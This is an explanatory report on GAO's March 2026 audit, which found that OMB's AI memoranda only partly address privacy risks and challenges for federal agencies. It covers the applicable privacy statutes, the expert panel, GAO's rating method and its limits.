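# GAO's March 2026 Report on Privacy Gaps in OMB's AI Guidance for Federal Agencies

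## What did GAO find, and what are GAO, OMB and federal privacy rules?

U.S. federal agencies collect large amounts of personal data to run programs such as health insurance and student loans, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for the executive branch, issues the AI guidance that they all follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in a report published on March 26, 2026, that this guidance only partly addresses privacy.

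For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO convened a panel of twelve experts, who identified ten privacy risks from the use of AI. One is that AI can identify people in anonymized records by cross-referencing several datasets. Another is that personal data can be hard to remove from an AI system. GAO found that OMB's AI guidance does not specify the types of privacy risk that agencies should consider when they update their policies.

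The experts also described thirteen obstacles that organizations face in using AI while protecting privacy. GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten of them and left out three, such as gaps in federal statutes, that OMB has no power to fix or could not reasonably cover. The guidance fully addressed two of the ten, the shortage of skills in the federal workforce and the difficulty of running AI with privacy protections at a large scale. It partially addressed the other eight. Four of these concern the resources available to agency staff, including best practices, protective technology, ways to measure privacy performance, and methods for testing models that contain sensitive information. Two concern the public, which often does not understand what it is consenting to and learns little about how agencies use its data. The last two are the difficulty of separating sensitive data from the rest of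 a dataset and the loss of performance that can follow when an agency removes data to protect privacy.

GAO made two recommendations to the director of OMB. One is to specify examples of known privacy risks for agencies to consider as they update their AI policies. The other is to issue guidance, or arrange for agencies to share information, on the eight partially addressed challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft report. It also did not respond when GAO shared its observations during the audit and asked why the guidance left these matters out.

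GAO audited OMB's guidance and assessed no other executive agency for this review, so the findings are not evidence that any particular agency has exposed or misused personal data. A rating of "fully addressed" means only that OMB has given agencies direction on the point. GAO noted that agencies still have to carry out that direction effectively.

### Three terms

GAO uses "risk" and "challenge" in narrow senses. A privacy risk is a harm to privacy that the use of AI could cause if nobody addresses it. A privacy challenge is an obstacle an organization faces in using AI while limiting those risks. For example, if a department trains a model on student borrowers' repayment records, one risk is that someone could use the model to infer which borrowers are seriously ill. A lack of software for masking the records before training would be a challenge.

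Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name, date of birth or Social Security number, along with any other information that can be linked to that person. For example, a loan balance of $23,400 does not identify anyone by itself, but it becomes PII when it is recorded with an account number that can be traced to the borrower.

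### GAO and OMB

GAO, part of the legislative branch, examines how the government spends public money, evaluates federal programs and recommends changes, but it cannot order an agency to adopt them. Its recommendations matter because Congress reads them and can act on them through hearings, budgets or new laws. GAO addressed the privacy assessment to six members of Congress, including the ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the Senate and House commerce committees. Congress does not always act on GAO's advice. In September 2013, GAO suggested that Congress consider strengthening the legal framework for consumer privacy, and by March 2026 no legislation had followed.

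OMB is part of the executive branch and works for the president. It develops federal privacy policy, helps agencies with privacy matters and oversees how they carry out the policy. It is also the main source of government-wide AI policy. OMB issues policy largely through circulars, which set standing policy, and numbered memoranda. GAO's assessment centers on two memoranda dated April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use and govern AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

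An OMB memorandum directs agencies, but members of the public generally cannot enforce it. OMB's 2016 memorandum on the duties of agency privacy officials, for instance, states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Statutes override such guidance, and OMB can propose changes to them but cannot make any. An agency that adopts an AI tool must therefore still follow every privacy statute that applied to it before, even where OMB's guidance has gaps. But those gaps leave the agency without direction on how to apply rules from 1974, 2002 and 2016 that were not written with such tools in mind.

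In a September 2022 GAO review, privacy officials at 20 of 24 major agencies reported that applying privacy requirements to new technologies, including AI, was a challenge. Thirteen of the 20 attributed this to a lack of federal guidance or a lack of knowledge and expertise. The answers predate the 2025 memoranda, so they show that agencies wanted help but not whether the memoranda provided it.

### The rules that apply with or without AI

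A student loan file can illustrate what the existing rules do. A hypothetical borrower's file at the Department of Education contains a name, a Social Security number, a family income, a college and several years of payments.

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs what the department may keep in the file and to whom it may show it. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, an agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a law or presidential order requires it to accomplish. It may not disclose a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person concerned, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. For example, employees may see a record they need to do their jobs, and a court may order its release. The exception that comes up most often in the debate over AI is the "routine use", which allows an agency to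 disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record, if it has announced that use in advance. If the department had announced that it passes overdue accounts to a collection contractor, for instance, it would not need the individual borrower's consent to do so.

The act also lets a borrower ask for a copy of the file and request a correction if, for example, it shows a missed payment that the borrower believes was made on time. The department must acknowledge the request within ten working days. If it refuses to make the correction, the borrower can appeal within the department and then sue. A person harmed by an agency's intentional or willful violation can recover actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000, plus legal costs. When a contractor operates a records system on an agency's behalf, the agency must apply the act's requirements to that system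 too. The act defines an "individual" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so its protections don't extend to people on temporary visas.

Most of these duties apply to what the act calls a "system of records," a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. In *Privacy Act*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, cites a 1996 appeals court decision on this definition. The court noted that an agency must actually look people up by name, not just be able to. A loan database that staff search by Social Security number meets the test, but a copy of the same data that analysts use only to compute averages may not.

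An agency with a system of records must publish a system of records notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice for the loan database would list the kinds of people and information in it, where the information comes from, each routine use, how the department stores and disposes of the records, and how borrowers can find out whether it has a file on them and contest its contents. The department must give 30 days' notice and let the public comment before it adds a new use. The notice describes the system as a whole, and the department doesn't send it to individual borrowers, but the form that collects their data must state why the department wants the data, what routine uses it may make of them, and what happens if the applicant declines to answer.

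Congress later added rules for computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records to check whether people qualify for benefits or owe money. These rules cover federal loans. If the department wanted to match its borrowers against another agency's wage records, the two agencies would first need a written agreement on the purpose of the match, the data it would use and how they would protect the data. The department generally could not deny or cut a borrower's assistance because of a match until it had independently verified the information and given the borrower notice and time to object.

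The E-Government Act of 2002 approaches the same file from the side of the technology. Before an agency develops or buys an information system that handles identifiable information about the public, it must carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a written analysis of what happens to that information. The act lists seven things for a PIA to address:

- what information the agency will collect
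- why it is collecting it
- how it intends to use it
- with whom it will share it
- what notice people will get and what chance to consent
- how the agency will secure the information
- whether it is creating a system of records under the Privacy Act

The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment. The agency publishes it where practicable, with exceptions for security reasons and sensitive information.

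If the department replaced its loan database with a new platform, it would have to finish a PIA before it bought the platform. Later changes can require an update. *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003) lists such changes, including applying new technology to an existing system in a way that significantly changes how it manages personal information, merging databases, and systematically adding data from commercial sources. The guidance also requires the agency to record the choices it made about the system as a result of the assessment. Agencies use a system of records notice to tell the public that a set of records exists and who may receive them. The PIA is supposed to make the agency think through the dangers of a system while it can still change the design.

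Circular A-130, OMB's general policy on federal information, turns these separate duties into a standing program. The current version, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, dates from July 2016 and applies across the executive branch, except to national security systems. Each agency must run a privacy program, keep an inventory of the systems that handle PII and reduce that PII to the minimum it needs. It must also take steps to end unnecessary uses of Social Security numbers. For the loan file, the department has to ask whether it needs the Social Security number or could use an account number instead. The circular calls the PIA a "living document" that the agency must revise whenever changes in technology or practice alter the privacy risks.

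The senior agency official for privacy is responsible for all this. The head of each agency designates this official to lead its privacy program but remains ultimately responsible. OMB's 2016 memorandum on the role, M-16-24, calls for someone at the level of a deputy assistant secretary or the equivalent, with the expertise and authority to direct the program and regular contact with the agency's leadership. The official must begin their review at the earliest stage of planning. For example, if the Department of Education wanted a model to flag borrowers likely to default, the official should weigh the privacy risks before anyone builds or buys it.

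Two interagency councils connect these officials with their counterparts at other agencies, and GAO suggested that OMB use them to share advice on AI and privacy. The Federal Privacy Council, which President Obama created by executive order in 2016, is the main forum where agencies work together on privacy practice. The Chief AI Officer Council, which M-25-21 directs OMB to convene, coordinates how agencies develop and use AI. OMB chairs both councils. It could use them to carry out GAO's second recommendation without writing a new memorandum, because that recommendation allows OMB to share information instead of issuing formal guidance.

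## What does OMB's guidance require agencies to do about privacy?

OMB's AI guidance contains few privacy rules of its own. Besides following existing privacy law, agencies must align their internal privacy policies with the new memoranda and involve their privacy officials when they buy AI that handles PII. The most detailed duties, including a written assessment of the effects on privacy, apply only to "high-impact" AI.

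### How the current memoranda came about

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, but OMB had not yet done so when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required OMB to set minimum risk management practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, according to Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). OMB responded on March 28, 2024, with the memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), known as M-24-10.

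President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and M-24-10 initially stayed in force. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB sixty days to revise M-24-10. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, known as M-25-21. The same day, OMB replaced its earlier memorandum on AI purchasing with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

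The new administration's main concern was how quickly agencies adopted AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

Privacy had not been a focus of M-24-10 either. Friedler and Selbst offer two explanations. The first, which their article describes as anecdotal, is that some people in government believe the Privacy Act of 1974 is already sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify internally. The second is that OMB's privacy staff work in a different office from the one that led the drafting, which may also have contributed. This is an insider's account, since Sorelle Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House.

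### Duties that apply to AI in general

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 opens by calling for a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach." It directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements while maintaining strong safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, with exceptions for national security systems and most research.

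Each large agency had to publish an AI strategy within 180 days, by September 30, 2025. Most of what the strategy must cover relates to adopting AI, including computing infrastructure, access to good data and hiring. It must also include plans for managing AI risks, including those to privacy.

By a second deadline of December 29, 2025, 270 days after OMB issued the memorandum, every agency had to review its internal policies on information technology, data, cybersecurity and privacy, and update them where necessary. OMB gave examples of what to review for the first three topics, such as continuous monitoring of systems under cybersecurity, but gave none for privacy. In its first recommendation, GAO asks OMB to provide some. OMB also said that agency policies should favor models built with less data where possible, which would tend to reduce the amount of personal information involved.

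By the same date, agencies were to write a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The policy should define acceptable uses and set safeguards against "undue risk," a term OMB left each agency to interpret.

Agencies must also share their custom-built AI code, including models, with the rest of the government. An agency can decline if sharing would create an identifiable risk to individual privacy. OMB warns that models "may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them" and tells agencies to assess that risk. For example, if the Department of Education trained a model on borrowers' files and shared it with another department, a user there might be able to extract facts about a borrower without seeing the files. OMB says the risk varies by model and agencies should not assume a model is as sensitive as its training data, but it does not explain how to measure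 the difference.

### High-impact AI

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include privacy, civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services.

An agency could therefore run millions of tax records through a tool that drafts background summaries without having to meet any of the extra requirements, as long as the summaries are not a principal basis for such a decision. OMB designed the category to cover harmful decisions, and its definition of risk does not include the privacy of data fed into a model.

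OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several involve watching or identifying individuals, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring by law enforcement. Others cover medical diagnosis, applications for federal loans and benefits, and hiring for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the conclusion at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each determination, as far as law and policy allow.

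The phrase "principal basis" leaves agencies considerable discretion in deciding which AI uses are high-impact. OMB states that AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but also that AI can form part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact. For example, pre-employment screening is on the list, but the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, adds to the uncertainty because a footnote restates the definition with the words "the primary basis," which would exclude an output that is one of several important grounds for a decision.

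For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor the AI for adverse effects, including possible violations of privacy law
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
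- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, eight days after GAO published its report, to document that they had put these practices in place. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

Privacy comes up most directly in the impact assessment. The agency has to describe the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, how it collected and prepared the data, and the potential effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The part on effects should refer to the system's privacy impact assessment (PIA) where relevant. The agency must also set a schedule for reassessment and summarize the costs. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the AI then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish the assessment.

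A waiver is one of two ways an agency can be excused from the minimum practices. A chief AI officer may waive one or more of them for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver, as far as law and policy allow.

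The other way is a pilot program, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. OMB sets no maximum number of participants or months, so a pilot could process a large amount of personal data before the full requirements apply.

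### Rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies. M-25-22, which covers these purchases, contains OMB's most specific privacy instructions. They apply whenever an agency buys AI that will handle PII, or a contractor uses such AI on the agency's behalf. The agency must have policies and contract terms that ensure compliance with privacy law. Its senior agency official for privacy must have "early and ongoing involvement," starting while the agency is defining what it needs and before it invites bids. At that stage the official can argue for a product that uses less data, a change that could require renegotiation after the contract is signed.

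OMB also requires contracts with vendors to include terms on the use of government data, based on a process that each agency sets up. OMB says this process should let a vendor collect and keep agency information only when reasonably necessary for the contract. It should also ensure that contracts permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on the outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. M-25-21 contains a similar recommendation. The vendor needs only the agency's consent, not that of the people whose records are in the data. The bar also doesn't cover a model that the vendor trains solely for the agency.

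After buying an AI system, an agency must monitor it to identify and reduce new privacy risks. These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. They do not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, even if an employee uses one to write about a named person.

The privacy entry in the memorandum's list of required contract terms mistakenly refers readers to section 3(c), which is about buying American-made AI. The privacy instructions are in section 3(d).

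In December 2025 OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which covers large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI." Agencies must write into their contracts that the models will be truthful and ideologically neutral, and they had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It sets no privacy requirement and does not contain the word "privacy."

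M-26-04 could still help privacy officials indirectly. Agencies must request a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as how the developer trained the model and what risks it identified. OMB allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, so a privacy official could check them for information about personal data. How useful they are will depend on what vendors choose to report. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

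### An example: flagging suspicious benefit claims

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy a model that scores each new claim for signs of fraud. Claims with high scores go to an investigator, and the agency holds payment until the investigator clears them.

The privacy official should join the project before the agency asks for bids. They might ask whether the model needs claimants' medical notes or could work from payment dates and bank details alone. The E-Government Act separately requires a privacy impact assessment before the purchase. The agency must also initially judge whether the tool is likely to be high-impact and, when practicable, tell bidders what it decided. The contract would limit how long the vendor may keep the claims and bar it from using them to improve the product it sells to others.

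Section 6(m) of M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services. A high score from the benefits office's model is enough to stop a payment, so the office would have a weak case if it objected that the investigator makes the final decision. Its case would be stronger if the model only changed the order in which investigators read claims and payments continued in the meantime. The office could then submit a written explanation to the chief AI officer and possibly avoid the minimum practices.

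The agency could also begin with a pilot in one region. It would have to let claimants opt out "when possible," but it would probably conclude that this was not possible, because people committing fraud could leave the program.

Before full deployment, the agency must test the model. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. Investigators would then go through all the records of 5,750 people, about 86% of whom had done nothing wrong. If the vendor refuses to share the model's code, the agency can still run the test by submitting sample claims and checking the scores.

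In the impact assessment, the agency would compare the money it expects to save with the results of its current checks and describe the past claims used to build the model. In the privacy part, it could refer to the PIA and explain, for example, who can see a claimant's score and how the agency will correct a false alarm. A colleague from outside the project would review the document, and a named official would accept the remaining risk.

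Once the model is running, investigators need training in what a score does and doesn't show. The agency has to watch for changes, such as a new claim form that causes the model to flag more honest people. Where appropriate, it must also offer a way to submit feedback. It can handle appeals by extending its existing process for benefit disputes.

A claimant whose payment stops should therefore be able to get a human review. But M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell the claimant that a model flagged the claim. Another law may require some notice. For example, the Privacy Act's matching rules can require it if the tool compares claims with another agency's records.

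### What OMB changed from M-24-10

The two general AI memoranda share much of their structure. OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700, by Friedler and Selbst's count, but kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that fails the minimum practices. OMB merged M-24-10's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, high-impact AI. The largest changes for individuals are in what an agency must tell them and what choice it must give them.

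| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Tell people who use a service that it relies on AI, if the AI is likely to affect them | Dropped, though agencies still publish an inventory of their AI uses |
| Plain-language documentation | Explain each system in plain language in the inventory | No such requirement in the memorandum, which leaves the inventory's details to separate instructions |
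| Consultation | Consult affected communities and seek public feedback, where appropriate | Provide a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them, and how to contact the agency | Dropped |
| Appeal | Provide human review where practicable, and other human oversight where an appeal is not possible | Provide human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
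| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in pilots when possible |

The claimant in the example mainly loses the notice. M-24-10 listed "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as a decision that an agency had to disclose, although the agency could delay disclosure during an active law enforcement investigation. Losing the opt-out makes no difference here, because M-24-10 already exempted AI that agencies use solely against fraud. The claimant can still appeal, but the appeal is less useful if they don't know that a model was involved and so can't argue that it made a mistake.

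OMB's newer guidance allows more passive consultation. Under M-24-10, an agency with a fraud model did not have to consult the people it was investigating, but OMB told it to consider when to consult outside experts or civil society groups about the technology. Under M-25-21, a feedback form could be enough to meet the agency's consultation duty.

OMB's reasons for its cuts are not always clear, and Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some may have been intended only to shorten the text. They see the removal of individual notice and opt-out as more deliberate, a shift away from individual rights and toward managing risk within the agency. The texts support that reading, since OMB removed notice and opt-out as general requirements but kept most of the steps that agencies carry out internally.

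Several smaller changes also affect privacy. M-24-10 required agencies to identify further risks specific to each use of AI, and gave privacy as an example. M-25-21 only encourages them to do so. M-24-10's list of presumed rights-impacting uses included detecting people's emotions, copying a person's voice without consent, workplace surveillance and monitoring public housing tenants. None of these is on the new list, though a particular use could still meet the general definition of high-impact AI. The presumption is also narrower. It used to apply when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed decision, and now the AI must be a principal basis for that decision.

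The newer text is stronger in other places. M-24-10's impact assessment covered "potential risks" without naming privacy, whereas OMB now requires agencies to document potential effects on privacy and points them to the PIA. The instruction to update internal privacy policies is also new. The warning that models can reveal their training data now applies more broadly, but it no longer includes a call for analysis. In M-24-10, it applied only when an agency was deciding whether to share or release a model, and it called for an analysis of that specific model.

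The stronger individual protections in M-24-10 were in force only briefly. Agencies had to follow its minimum practices from December 1, 2024, but could ask OMB for up to a year more for uses that could not feasibly comply in time. OMB replaced the memorandum four months after that deadline, so there was little time to learn whether the notices and opt-outs worked.

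## How did GAO test the guidance, and how strong is the test?

GAO compiled a list of privacy problems from an expert panel and checked whether five OMB documents addressed them. This is good evidence of what OMB left out, but weaker evidence of how much the omissions matter, because GAO's middle rating is very broad and GAO did not examine what agencies did with the guidance.

### How the audit changed course

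When GAO began work in July 2024, it originally planned to check whether three agencies had completed the privacy tasks assigned to them by Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. OMB had four tasks, including asking the public how to revise its guidance on privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The National Science Foundation (NSF) had three, including funding a network of privacy researchers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, had to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an analysis can reveal about any one person.

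President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then, OMB had asked for public comments and NSF had funded its network. NIST published its guidelines that March. GAO described these actions in the background section of its report but no longer assessed them against the order.

After OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22 in April 2025, GAO shifted its review to the two memoranda and some of the general policies behind them. It rated the guidance as it stood in January 2026 and published the results on March 26, twenty months after starting the review.

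GAO did the audit under the authority of its head, the Comptroller General. It used the same authority for another AI review after the April memoranda. GAO addressed the privacy report to Senators Maria Cantwell, Martin Heinrich and Ron Wyden and Representatives Frank Pallone, Robert Garcia and Lori Trahan. It doesn't describe the audit as a response to a request from any of them, and it began the work under a Democratic president, to check on that president's agencies. These facts count against a partisan motive, which readers might suspect because all six recipients are Democrats.

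### The expert panel

The panel met online from January 13 to 15, 2025, days before the change of administration. To find candidates, GAO used a list of experts from its 2024 work on generative AI, the membership of its earlier AI panels, and suggestions from within GAO. It sorted the candidates into three areas of expertise:

- developing tools that protect personal data in AI
- managing or using AI that handles such data
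- shaping policy and law on AI and privacy

GAO also sorted them by employer. The final panel had three people each from federal agencies, academia, nongovernmental organizations and private industry. GAO considered gender balance as well.

The academics included Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who helped invent differential privacy, and Jennifer King, who works on data policy at Stanford. Jeramie Scott directed work on surveillance at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Deirdre Mulligan was a senior technology official in the Biden White House, but nobody on the panel worked for OMB. The industry members included the chief privacy officer of Workday, a business software company.

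GAO asked the panelists to disclose investments, income, positions and relationships that could affect what they said, and none reported a conflict that would prevent them from taking part. Still, people who work on privacy are likely to consider it important. They are well suited to listing obstacles, but a panel with more program managers might have put more weight on the resources needed to remove those obstacles.

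Before the meeting, GAO sent the experts its definitions of "risk" and "challenge." It then asked about public and private organizations in general, not only federal agencies. GAO recorded the discussion, including the video chat messages. One analyst corrected each transcript against the audio, and another checked the corrections.

GAO's staff then turned the transcripts into lists of ten risks, thirteen challenges and possible remedies. GAO doesn't report whether the panel approved the final wording or how many experts supported each item, so a point that one expert raised could appear next to one that all twelve stressed. GAO calls the lists "non-exhaustive" and cautions that the experts spoke for themselves, not their employers, and that others with similar backgrounds might disagree.

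### How GAO scored the guidance

GAO checked whether OMB's AI guidance highlighted specific types of risk similar to those the experts had named, but it gave no ratings for the risks. It rated how the guidance addressed the challenges on a three-step scale.

GAO first removed the three challenges that it thought OMB guidance could not address: gaps in AI and privacy law, the time it takes to turn new AI requirements into law, and "privacy skepticism," the belief that privacy is unattainable, which can discourage people from trying to protect it.

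Removing the three probably made OMB's score look better, but it also took out one issue that OMB can influence. The experts had warned that agencies could use the Privacy Act's routine use exception to feed data into AI more extensively than intended. GAO notes that agencies and OMB often have discretion over what qualifies as a routine use. GAO left this warning out of the ratings because it had classified the warning under gaps in the law.

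GAO rated each remaining challenge "fully addressed" if the guidance covered all of its components, "partially addressed" if it covered some aspects, and "not addressed" if it covered none. Two analysts reviewed the guidance to reach agreement on the ratings. GAO does not report how often they initially disagreed or provide a checklist of each challenge's components.

GAO then sent OMB its preliminary assessments and gave it a chance to point out anything GAO had missed. By January 2026, OMB had not identified any other guidance that addressed the challenges. This check would have been more valuable if OMB had engaged with it. In GAO's December 2023 audit of federal AI requirements, OMB agreed with one recommendation and disputed another, saying it had recently acted. Here OMB offered no defense, which could mean that it had none or that it chose not to take part.

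### Which documents GAO read

GAO compared the challenges with the two April 2025 memoranda and three older documents. GAO says it chose the older documents because the memoranda refer to them, but this doesn't quite match the memoranda's citations.

| OMB document | Subject | Cited in the April 2025 memoranda? | Assessed by GAO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (2025) | Using and governing AI | One of the two | Yes |
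| M-25-22 (2025) | Buying AI | One of the two | Yes |
| Circular A-130 (2016) | Managing federal information, including privacy programs | In both | Yes |
| M-25-05 (2025) | Open government data | In both | Yes |
| M-19-23 (2019) | Learning agendas, personnel and planning for the use of evidence in policy | In neither | Yes |
| M-03-22 (2003) | Privacy impact assessments | In M-25-21 | No |
| M-16-24 (2016) | Senior agency officials for privacy | In M-25-22 | No |
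| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Political neutrality of language models | Issued later | No |

The most surprising omission is M-03-22, the 2003 memorandum in which OMB explains how to carry out PIAs. One of GAO's criticisms is that OMB doesn't explain how agencies should consider AI in PIAs, and OMB cites M-03-22 in the passage of M-25-21 that covers the privacy part of an AI impact assessment. Including the memorandum would probably not have changed the rating, since OMB wrote it long before the AI tools at issue existed. GAO also treats the 2016 circular, which it did assess, as OMB's most recent guidance on PIAs. But GAO doesn't explain why it left the older memorandum out.

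The other two omissions matter less. M-16-24 covers the role of privacy officials in general, and GAO describes it elsewhere in the report. OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, shortly before GAO's January cutoff, and it bears on privacy only through the model cards that agencies must request from vendors. GAO's experts recommended that agencies disclose such cards to build public trust, but M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to publish them. OMB could have raised any of the three omissions when GAO asked what it had missed.

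### Who judged the guidance

The panel ended eleven weeks before OMB issued the new memoranda, so the experts could not have evaluated them. GAO's analysts did that later.

Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington’s AI policy not addressed, audit find* correctly explains that the experts supplied the challenges and GAO compared them with the guidance. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI guidance falls short on privacy, watchdog says* instead reports that the panelists "found that OMB guidance only fully addressed two" of the challenges, and attributes the other eight ratings to them as well. MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus GAO Says* correctly reports that GAO reached its conclusion after convening the panel, but omits the document review in between.

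Accounts from the participants also distinguish the panel's work from GAO's. GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026), a blog post for the general public, presents the experts' concerns separately from what GAO found in the guidance. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) employs one of the panelists, and its *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026) credits the panel with identifying the thirteen challenges and GAO with making the recommendations. The panelists' expertise therefore supports the list of challenges but not the score of two out of ten.

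A list from January 2025 is, for the most part, a fair test of guidance from April. The experts discussed AI and personal data in general, and problems such as separating sensitive records from a large dataset did not change when OMB replaced a memorandum. Brookings saw the new memoranda as largely a continuation of earlier policy. The timing also has an advantage, because the experts could not have tailored their comments to criticize memoranda that did not yet exist. However, GAO doesn't say when its staff finished drawing up the lists, so the memoranda could have influenced that work.

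A bigger limitation is that GAO compared the new guidance only with the experts' list, not with M-24-10. It therefore made no finding on protections that OMB had removed, such as notice of adverse decisions.

### Expert opinion as the standard

No law that GAO cites requires OMB to publish a list of AI privacy risks or privacy metrics. GAO measured the guidance against what the experts considered difficult, so a rating of "partially addressed" does not mean OMB broke a rule. Someone could accept all of GAO's facts and still think OMB should leave these details to the agencies.

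GAO included Circular A-130 in its comparison and found that the documents together fell short on eight challenges. Including the circular largely answers another argument OMB could have made, that it kept M-25-21 narrow on purpose. In the section on scope, OMB writes that the memorandum does not address "general issues related to Federal information and information systems" and that agencies should read it together with more general policies.

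Some evidence from outside the panel supports the experts' list. The list is consistent with the difficulties that agency privacy officials reported to GAO in 2022. GAO also found that the experts' comments matched its earlier work on financial companies, in which it warned that AI models could expose sensitive data or reveal the identities of people in anonymized records.

GAO states that it followed generally accepted government auditing standards, which require enough appropriate evidence to give a reasonable basis for the findings. GAO writes these standards itself, in the *Yellow Book*, and its statement doesn't mean that anyone outside GAO checked the ratings.

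### What the ratings can and cannot show

"Partially addressed" covers a very wide range, because guidance receives that rating if it has at least one relevant passage but lacks at least one component. GAO gave the rating, for instance, to OMB's guidance on both the trade-off between performance and privacy and best practices. On the trade-off, GAO credited OMB for general advice on testing and monitoring AI, although it found that the guidance did not specifically discuss the trade-off. On best practices, OMB had issued fairly detailed privacy rules for buying AI, but GAO found that direction was missing for agencies that build their own.

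The top rating can be generous too. GAO found that OMB fully addressed the challenge of running AI with privacy protections at a large scale. But the passages it cites are mainly about adopting AI faster and hiring people who have deployed it before. Privacy appears in them once, in a list of areas that agencies should fund and staff. A stricter reviewer could have rated this challenge "partially addressed." Some of the eight might also have received higher ratings from a more lenient reviewer.

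The count of two out of ten is therefore a rough summary. GAO's findings about individual omissions are more reliable, because readers can check them against OMB's guidance without accepting GAO's scale or its choice of experts. For example, GAO points out that the guidance names no differential privacy tools that agencies could use.

GAO also found that OMB doesn't specify which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies, and this finding holds up when stated that precisely. In M-25-21, OMB lists factors that can make AI risky and notes that the list leaves out risks to the privacy of data used to train or run a model. GAO reads this as an acknowledgment of the gap. But OMB does name a specific privacy risk elsewhere in the memorandum, where it warns that a model may reveal details of its training data. GAO mentions that warning when it rates one of the challenges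 but not when it discusses the risks.

GAO assessed no agency other than OMB, which is the largest gap in the audit. It interviewed officials at Commerce and NSF, but mainly about their work under Biden's revoked order. Its warning that agencies "will be hindered" without more direction is therefore a reasonable prediction, not something it observed. Agencies can draw on NIST's voluntary frameworks for AI and privacy, and some may have written good policies without further help from OMB.

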